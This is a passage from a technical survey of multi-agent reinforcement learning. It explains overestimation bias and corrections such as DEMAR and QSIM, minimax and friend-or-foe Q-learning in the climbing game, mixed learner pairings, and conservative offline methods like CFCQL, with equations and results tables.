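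$$e - \frac{2e}{m+1} = e\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

With five actions and $e = 1$, the maximum is 0.67 too high. If the team value is the sum of ten such agents' values, it is 6.7 too high. The discount factor slightly reduces this error in the target.

The bias is largest when all actions have equal true values. If one action's true value exceeds the others by more than $2e$, the errors cannot change which action ranks first, and this bias disappears. QMIX also multiplies each agent's error by the slope of the mixing function, so the same ten agents add a bias of only 0.67 if every slope is 0.1.

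If each joint value has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, *QSIM* bounds the error for $N$ agents by $\sigma\sqrt{2N\ln m}$, which grows only with the square root of $N$. The two results are compatible because $\sigma$ itself grows with $\sqrt N$ when a team adds its agents' values, so the error can grow in proportion to $N$.

### Taking the lowest of several estimates

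Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, combine two corrections in DEMAR. The first trains several copies of the agents' networks and of the mixing network. For each target, DEMAR uses the lowest estimate from a random subset of the copies, first for each agent's actions and then for the team value.

The next table shows the effect of the first minimum in the example above, assuming that the copies make independent errors.

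| Estimates in the minimum | Average error per agent | Sum for ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | +6.7 |
| 2 | +0.26 | +2.6 |
| 3 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 4 | −0.18 | −1.8 |

Taking the minimum of three estimates happens to cancel the error in this example, but the right number depends on how many actions have similar values. In practice, the copies learn from the same data and share some of their errors, and taking the minimum cannot remove those shared errors.

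The second correction limits the slopes of the mixing function. If a target is too high by $\Delta y$, one training step with learning rate $\alpha$ raises the team value by approximately

$$2\alpha\,\Delta y \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\right)^2.$$

Halving every slope therefore reduces the rise to a quarter. In QMIX, the slopes can also grow as the agents' values grow, so one overestimate makes the next spread faster. DEMAR penalises the size of the weights and biases that the hypernetworks produce. The same formula applies to correct increases, so the penalty also slows useful learning. Yang and colleagues found that overestimation remained when the penalty was too small and that performance suffered when it was too large.

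DEMAR was tested on three tasks with moving particles and on four StarCraft maps with random noise of up to 0.02 added to every input. QMIX's values rose out of control on all seven tasks, while DEMAR learned stably on all of them. Each of the other corrections tested failed on at least one task. On the map with five marines against six, neither of DEMAR's two parts was enough alone.

On six of the seven tasks, the best setting used only one copy of each agent's network. The improvement on those tasks came from the penalty and the copies of the mixing network, so a designer can start with one copy of each agent's network. DEMAR has five settings to tune. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with the penalty, then adjusting the number of mixing networks, and adding copies of the agents' networks only if the values still rise.

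### Averaging over similar actions

QSIM replaces the maximum in the target with a weighted average. It starts from the joint action with the highest team value and considers every joint action that differs from it in at most one agent's action. For ten agents with five actions each, this takes 50 evaluations instead of 9.8 million. Alternatives that resemble the agent's preferred action get more weight. To measure resemblance, QSIM trains a network to predict the agents' next observations and compares the network's representations of the actions.

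An average cannot exceed the highest value in it, so the target is never above QMIX's. However, the weights in the published formula add up to one for each agent separately, so an implementation has to divide them by the number of agents. Otherwise, a team of ten would get a target value roughly ten times too large.

The paper also tested both versions of Weighted QMIX. The table gives the median final win rates over five runs on the four maps where QSIM gained most over QMIX.

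| Map | QMIX | Weighted, optimistic | Weighted, central | QSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines against 9 | 69.4% | 64.8% | 55.8% | **96.6%** |
| 10 marines against 11 | 76.0% | 70.8% | 76.3% | **97.9%** |
| Mixed force, 10 against 12 | 38.3% | 49.8% | 45.2% | **75.6%** |
| Mixed force, 8 against 9 | 15.0% | 41.9% | 0.4% | **57.1%** |

Optimistic weighting beat QMIX on both mixed-force maps but did worse on five of the eight maps in the full comparison. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 points on the larger mixed-force map. These battles therefore provide no consistent evidence that QMIX's main problem is too little optimism, and lowering the targets helped more reliably than optimistic weighting did.

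Weighting all the alternatives equally also beat QMIX, though by less than weighting them by similarity, so part of QSIM's gain comes from averaging itself. QSIM took about 0.3% more time per training step than QMIX. Its lead was smaller on a version of the benchmark that randomises unit types and starting positions, where the same action can have very different effects.

### Optimism and caution together

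A training program can combine optimism about teammates with caution about estimates if it has several networks $Q_h$, each of which estimates the value of every joint action. It then values an agent's action at

$$\max_{a_{-i}}\;\min_h\; Q_h(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The minimum is over the networks, and the maximum is over the teammates' possible actions. In the climbing game with three networks whose errors are at most 1, the minimum lowers each value by 0.5 on average. The value of action a is then about 10.5, and it is always higher than those of b and c.

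Independent learners can also combine optimistic updates with pessimistic targets, by training several hysteretic networks and using the lowest of their estimates in the target. This doesn't protect them from lucky rewards, because every network learns from the same rewards.

Taking the minimum of several estimates can also cancel optimism, because it lowers values most where errors are largest, which is usually for joint actions the team has rarely tried. If the three estimates for (a, a) have independent errors of up to 12 and those for (b, b) have errors of up to 1, the minimum averages 5 for (a, a) and 6.5 for (b, b). The team then prefers (b, b) and collects even less data about (a, a). Directed exploration helps because more data on (a, a) reduces both the error and the correction.

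QSIM carries a different risk because it averages over changes in the agents' actions, not over repeated estimates of one joint action. Suppose a team could reach the climbing game and play (a, a) there for 11. If the agents' other actions each have a similarity of 0.5 to action a, QSIM's default weights pass back a value of only 3.0, even when all the estimates are exact, so the team would prefer a safe reward of 5 at the earlier step. The published tests on matrix games and StarCraft do not isolate this effect, so it is worth checking in any task where mismatched actions greatly reduce the reward.

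Comparing three values for the same state and joint action helps to choose a correction: the factored value, the unrestricted network's value and the average return when the team plays that joint action and then follows its current policy. If only the factored value is too low for a good joint action, the cause is the restriction on the factored value or the mix of data, and weighting or directed exploration may help. If both learned values are above the average return, the targets need to be lowered.

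## When to assume the worst

A worst-case backup protects an agent against its teammates' choices by valuing each action at the lowest return those choices could bring, whereas taking the lowest of several estimates protects a team against errors in its own networks. The worst-case backup comes from competitive games. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) introduced minimax-Q for two players with exactly opposed interests.

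### The minimax-Q target

A minimax-Q agent sees its opponent's action $o$ after each step and keeps a value for every pair of actions. Its update is

$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{o} \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a,o).$$

The agent looks for the action probabilities $\pi$ that do best against the most damaging reply. It may need to randomise, because an opponent can exploit predictable play. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed choice loses to some reply, but choosing each action with equal probability breaks even on average against any reply.

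Littman tested the rule in a simplified soccer game on a 4 × 5 grid. Minimax-Q and ordinary Q-learning each trained for a million steps, once against a random player and once against a copy of themselves. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

| Policy | Against a hand-written player | Against its own challenger |
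|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against a random player | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against itself | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Ordinary, trained against a random player | 26.1 | 0 |
| Ordinary, trained against itself | **76.3** | 0 |

An ordinary learner did best against the hand-written player but lost every game against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The minimax-Q policies should have broken even with any challenger but did not, because a million steps were not quite enough for them to converge.

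In a zero-sum game, the worst case is also a reasonable forecast, since the opponent gains by causing it. In the climbing game, a teammate that causes a reward of −30 receives −30 too, so it has no incentive to do so. For this reason, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider minimax-Q poorly motivated outside games of pure conflict.

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, offered a choice between two targets. For a foe, the agent uses the minimax value above. For a friend, it uses the maximum over both agents' actions:

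$$V(s) = \max_{a,\,o} Q(s,a,o).$$

The update does not test whether the other agent is a friend, so the designer has to know this beforehand. In a team with a shared reward, a central controller would use the same target as the friend update, which gives the climbing game a value of 11. This target does not break ties between equally good joint actions.

### The worst case in the climbing game

If each agent must pick a single action, both choose c under the worst-case rule. Each guarantees itself at least 0, and together they receive 5. If both would have cooperated, this is 6 less per round than the 11 they would have received from (a, a).

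If the agents can randomise, the row agent still can't guarantee more than 0, but the column agent can guarantee 1.40 by playing a with probability 6/47 (about 13%) and c otherwise. If the row agent plays c, the team then averages 4.36 instead of 5, so the column agent gives up 0.64 a round to guard against moves that its partner has no reason to make.

The two agents also assign different values to the game, although they share a reward. Suppose one of them can take a safe reward of 1 at an earlier step or lead the team into the climbing game. Ignoring discounting, the row agent would take the safe reward because it values the climbing game at 0, while the column agent would enter the game because it values it at 1.40. Both values are well below the 4.36 that the team would earn there.

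An independent learner can't compute the minimum directly, but it can approximate it by swapping the two learning rates of hysteretic Q-learning, so that bad outcomes count for more. With an optimism ratio of 0.1 and a random partner, the row agent's value for action a settles at −24.1 and its value for action c at 0.24. Such an agent also gives extra weight to bad luck, so it will avoid good actions that sometimes turn out badly by chance.

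### When the insurance is worth its price

A teammate that sometimes fails does not by itself justify assuming the worst. If the team has settled on (a, a), but the column agent malfunctions and plays b in a fraction $f$ of rounds, the team averages $11 - 41f$. If it had settled on (c, c), those rounds would give 0, for an average of $5 - 5f$. So (c, c) is better only when $f$ exceeds 1/6, or about 17%. If the row agent malfunctions instead, (c, c) averages $5 + f$, because (b, c) gives 6, and the threshold is 1/7, or about 14%.

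A designer who knows $f$ can therefore include failures at that rate in training and compare the average rewards. Under the worst-case rule, the agent chooses c even if the teammate fails only once in a million rounds. This rule makes sense when nobody can estimate $f$, or when even a rare reward of −30 is unacceptable, for instance because it represents a collision that could injure someone.

### Teammates trained by other methods

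A teammate that learns by another method is also hard to predict. Kapetanakis and Kudenko had reported that an agent using their FMQ heuristic could help an ordinary Q-learner reach the best joint action. In *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?* (2005), Sullivan, Panait and colleagues tested this with more pairings. They ran each pairing 30,000 times on each game, with 7,500 rounds per run. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended on the best joint action.

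| Pair | Climbing game | Partially stochastic | Fully stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 46.3 | 46.9 | 46.4 |
| Two FMQ learners | 100.0 | 100.0 | 14.2 |
| Two lenient learners | 99.2 | 99.8 | **92.9** |
| FMQ and ordinary | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.3 |
| Lenient and ordinary | 46.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| FMQ and lenient | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.4 |

FMQ helped an ordinary learner in the first two games, but in the fully stochastic game an FMQ learner and an ordinary learner together did far worse than two ordinary learners. Lenient learners almost always failed with an ordinary partner in both stochastic games, and with an FMQ partner in the fully stochastic one. In one run that Sullivan and colleagues plotted, the ordinary learner soon gave a and b low values and settled on c. The lenient learner was still optimistic about a and b, but with its partner always playing c, it eventually settled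 on c too.

Wei and Luke later found that mixed pairs fail mainly in games with relative overgeneralisation. When they paired LMRL2 with other methods at default settings, every pair solved Boutilier's game in all 10,000 runs and the penalty game in at least 84% of runs. In RO 2, where both immediate and later rewards favour the wrong action, two LMRL2 agents almost always succeeded, but LMRL2 with an ordinary, hysteretic, WoLF-PHC or SOoN partner succeeded in at most 14 of 10,000 runs. In RO 3, LMRL2 with an ordinary partner succeeded in 9% of runs, compared with 53% for two ordinary learners and 73% for two LMRL2 agents.

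In the Common Interest game, which has ties and random transitions, pairing a distributed Q-learner with an LMRL2 agent worked better than pairing two of either kind. The mixed pair succeeded in 99.97% of runs, compared with 99.7% for two LMRL2 agents and 21% for two distributed Q-learners. The distributed learner settles quickly, so the LMRL2 agent only has to find the best reply to a fixed partner.

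Neither study included a worst-case learner. In the climbing game, two such agents would receive 5, the same reward as a mixed pair that ends on (c, c). Assuming the worst would have helped those mixed pairs avoid some penalties during learning, but it would not have raised their final reward. It is most useful before an agent has any evidence about its partner. If the designer can log the partner's actions, the row agent can start with c and switch to a once the partner chooses a in more than about 61% of rounds, assuming the partner splits its other moves evenly.

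### Learning from a fixed dataset

A pessimistic backup does not prevent penalties during training, because the agents still have to explore. Two agents that play the climbing game at random receive −30 in two rounds out of nine on average. Even after both have settled on c, they receive it about once in 112 rounds if each makes a random move 20% of the time, as Littman's agents did. When penalties must not occur, the team can train in a simulator or learn offline from existing records.

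Offline learners need a different kind of pessimism. The Q-learning target uses the highest estimated value in the next state, which may belong to an action that rarely appears in the records. A network can give such an action almost any value. An online agent would try an overvalued action and correct the mistake, but an offline learner can't, and its backups carry the error to earlier states. Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with five agents that moved among three states and learned from 1,000 high-reward records. QMIX's value estimates grew exponentially, and its policy remained suboptimal.

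Conservative Q-learning, originally a single-agent method, adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right].$$

Here $\beta$ gives the probability of each action in the records, $\mu$ its probability under the policy being learned, and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. In a table, the loss is lowest when

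$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

An action's estimated value falls by $9\alpha$ if the new policy takes it ten times as often as it appears in the recorded data, and rises slightly if the policy takes it less often than it appears there. *XAI-Guided Conservative Decentralized Execution for Offline Multi-Agent Network Slicing* (2026) applies this kind of penalty separately to each agent's values in a system that divides up a mobile network.

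### Why the penalty grows with the team

Applying the penalty to joint actions multiplies the agents' ratios together. Suppose each agent in the climbing game's records independently played c 80% of the time and a and b 10% each. The pair (a, a) then makes up 1% of the records. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a policy that always plays (a, a) has a penalty of $0.1 \times (100 - 1) = 9.9$, which lowers its value from 11 to 1.1. The value of always playing (c, c) falls only from 5 to 4.94. The team therefore stays with (c, c), although (a, a) gives 11 in the records.

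Shao and colleagues' method, CFCQL, changes one agent's action at a time and leaves the teammates' recorded actions in place. It then takes a weighted average of the penalties, with weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to one:

$$\alpha\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\,\frac{\mu_i(a_i\mid s)}{\beta_i(a_i\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

The penalty for (a, a) is now $0.1 \times (10 - 1) = 0.9$, so its value is 10.1 and it stays ahead.

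With five agents that each play a in 10% of the records, the penalty when all five switch to a is $99{,}999\alpha$ for the joint version and still $9\alpha$ for CFCQL. Reducing $\alpha$ does not solve the problem, because if the joint penalty is brought down to 9.9, a policy in which one agent switches to a and the other four stay with c has a penalty of only 0.002, far too little to offset a network's errors. Shao and colleagues prove a matching result for the guaranteed performance. If every agent takes every action with probability at least $\epsilon$ in the records, the possible loss from the penalty grows with $1/\epsilon^n$ for $n$ agents under the joint version, but only with $1/\epsilon$ under CFCQL.

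Larger teams face another difficulty besides the penalty. In *Plan Better Amid Conservatism*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave each agent its own conservative values in a task where agents had to cover landmarks without colliding. The team's improvement over the recorded behaviour shrank as the number of agents rose from one to five, but not in a version of the task that required no cooperation. Pan and colleagues found that the policies got stuck at poor local peaks of the value function. Their method, OMAR, samples candidate actions, concentrates the search around those with high values and pulls the policy towards the best one.

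In *Partial Action Replacement*, Jin and Montana (2025) changed the target instead. In their simplest version, ICQL-QS, only one agent's next action comes from the new policy, and the other agents' actions come from the records. The table compares the methods on a landmark-covering task, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The ICQL-QS scores come from Jin and Montana, and the rest come from Shao and colleagues.

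| Source of the records | Joint penalty | OMAR | CFCQL | ICQL-QS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 45.6 | 34.4 | 62.2 | **77.7** |
| Play during training | 25.5 | 37.9 | 52.2 | **58.2** |
| Medium-level play | 14.3 | 47.9 | **65.0** | 62.5 |
| Expert play | 12.2 | **114.9** | 112.0 | 97.2 |

The joint penalty does worst with expert records, probably because experts try so few alternatives that any change looks extreme. Changing one agent at a time works best when the recorded agents acted nearly independently. Experts coordinate closely, so changing one agent's action can produce a combination that the records do not contain.

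Such comparisons need simple imitation as a control. In the StarCraft battle of five marines against six, with expert records, CFCQL won 84% of games and training with the joint penalty won 1%, but copying the recorded actions won 82%. With records of mixed quality, CFCQL won 76% and copying won 21%. Two methods that give more weight to copying actions with good outcomes won 76% and 78% on the mixed records, so CFCQL had no advantage over weighted copying.

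### Average teammates in the records

Replacing one agent's action at a time brings back the problem of averaging over teammates. In the climbing-game records above, the row agent's action a averages −1.9 against the partner's recorded actions, b averages 2.5 and c averages 4, so a target that keeps the partner's recorded action favours c. Jin and Montana acknowledge that their one-agent version can miss coordinated improvements. Their main method, SPaCQL, mixes targets that replace one agent's action, two agents' actions and so on, and gives less weight to targets for which several networks' estimates differ. *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (2026) points out that similar estimates do not mean good coordination, and trains a separate policy to choose which agents' actions to replace. CFCQL has a related limit when actions are discrete, because it uses QMIX, which restricts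 joint values.

An offline learner can also be optimistic about its teammates by raising the probability of recorded transitions that led to high values. The rationale is that the teammates are learning too and will play better than they did in the records. I2Q is the extreme case, since it assumes that teammates always give the best reply. In the climbing-game records, if each agent multiplies the weight of every action's best outcome by 20, the row agent values a at 6.55, b at 5.45 and c at 4.94, and the column agent also ranks a first.

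A conservative penalty reflects how much evidence the records contain about an action, while optimistic reweighting reflects what the teammates will do when the team acts. A designer can use both, but the optimism is justified only if all the agents retrain and start using their new policies together. If the column agent keeps its recorded behaviour, a row agent that switches to action a will average −1.9. Reweighting also can't help if (a, a) never occurs in the records, and it inflates lucky outcomes as other optimistic rules do.

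### Risk-averse and robust teams

Risk-averse learning gives extra weight to low returns without considering only the lowest. Robust learning prepares for the worst case within a limited set of possible environments or teammate policies. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that the two approaches can be mathematically equivalent, but criticises such caution because it can lead a team into relative overgeneralisation.

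The climbing game shows how strong this effect can be. A risk-averse counterpart of the exponential average values an action at

$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta r}\right],$$

where a larger $\eta$ means more caution. With $\eta = 0.1$, either agent prefers a to c only if its partner plays a at least 94% of the time, compared with 61% or 65% for an agent that uses the ordinary average. Two risk-averse agents that have settled on (a, a) will stay there only if each makes fewer than about 9% of its moves at random, compared with about 52% for averaging agents. Caution therefore makes the best joint action harder to reach and also easier to lose.

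One reply to the objection is to be cautious only about the environment. Suppose every payoff in the climbing game could be up to 2 lower than recorded. An agent that assumes the lowest payoffs but the best teammate actions values a at 9, b at 5 and c at 3, so it still chooses a. An independent learner can't easily separate uncertainty about payoffs from uncertainty about its teammates' actions.

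If the teammates really are unreliable, (c, c) may be the right choice. A designer can check this by training one cautious team and one optimistic team, then making an agent in each fail at several rates.
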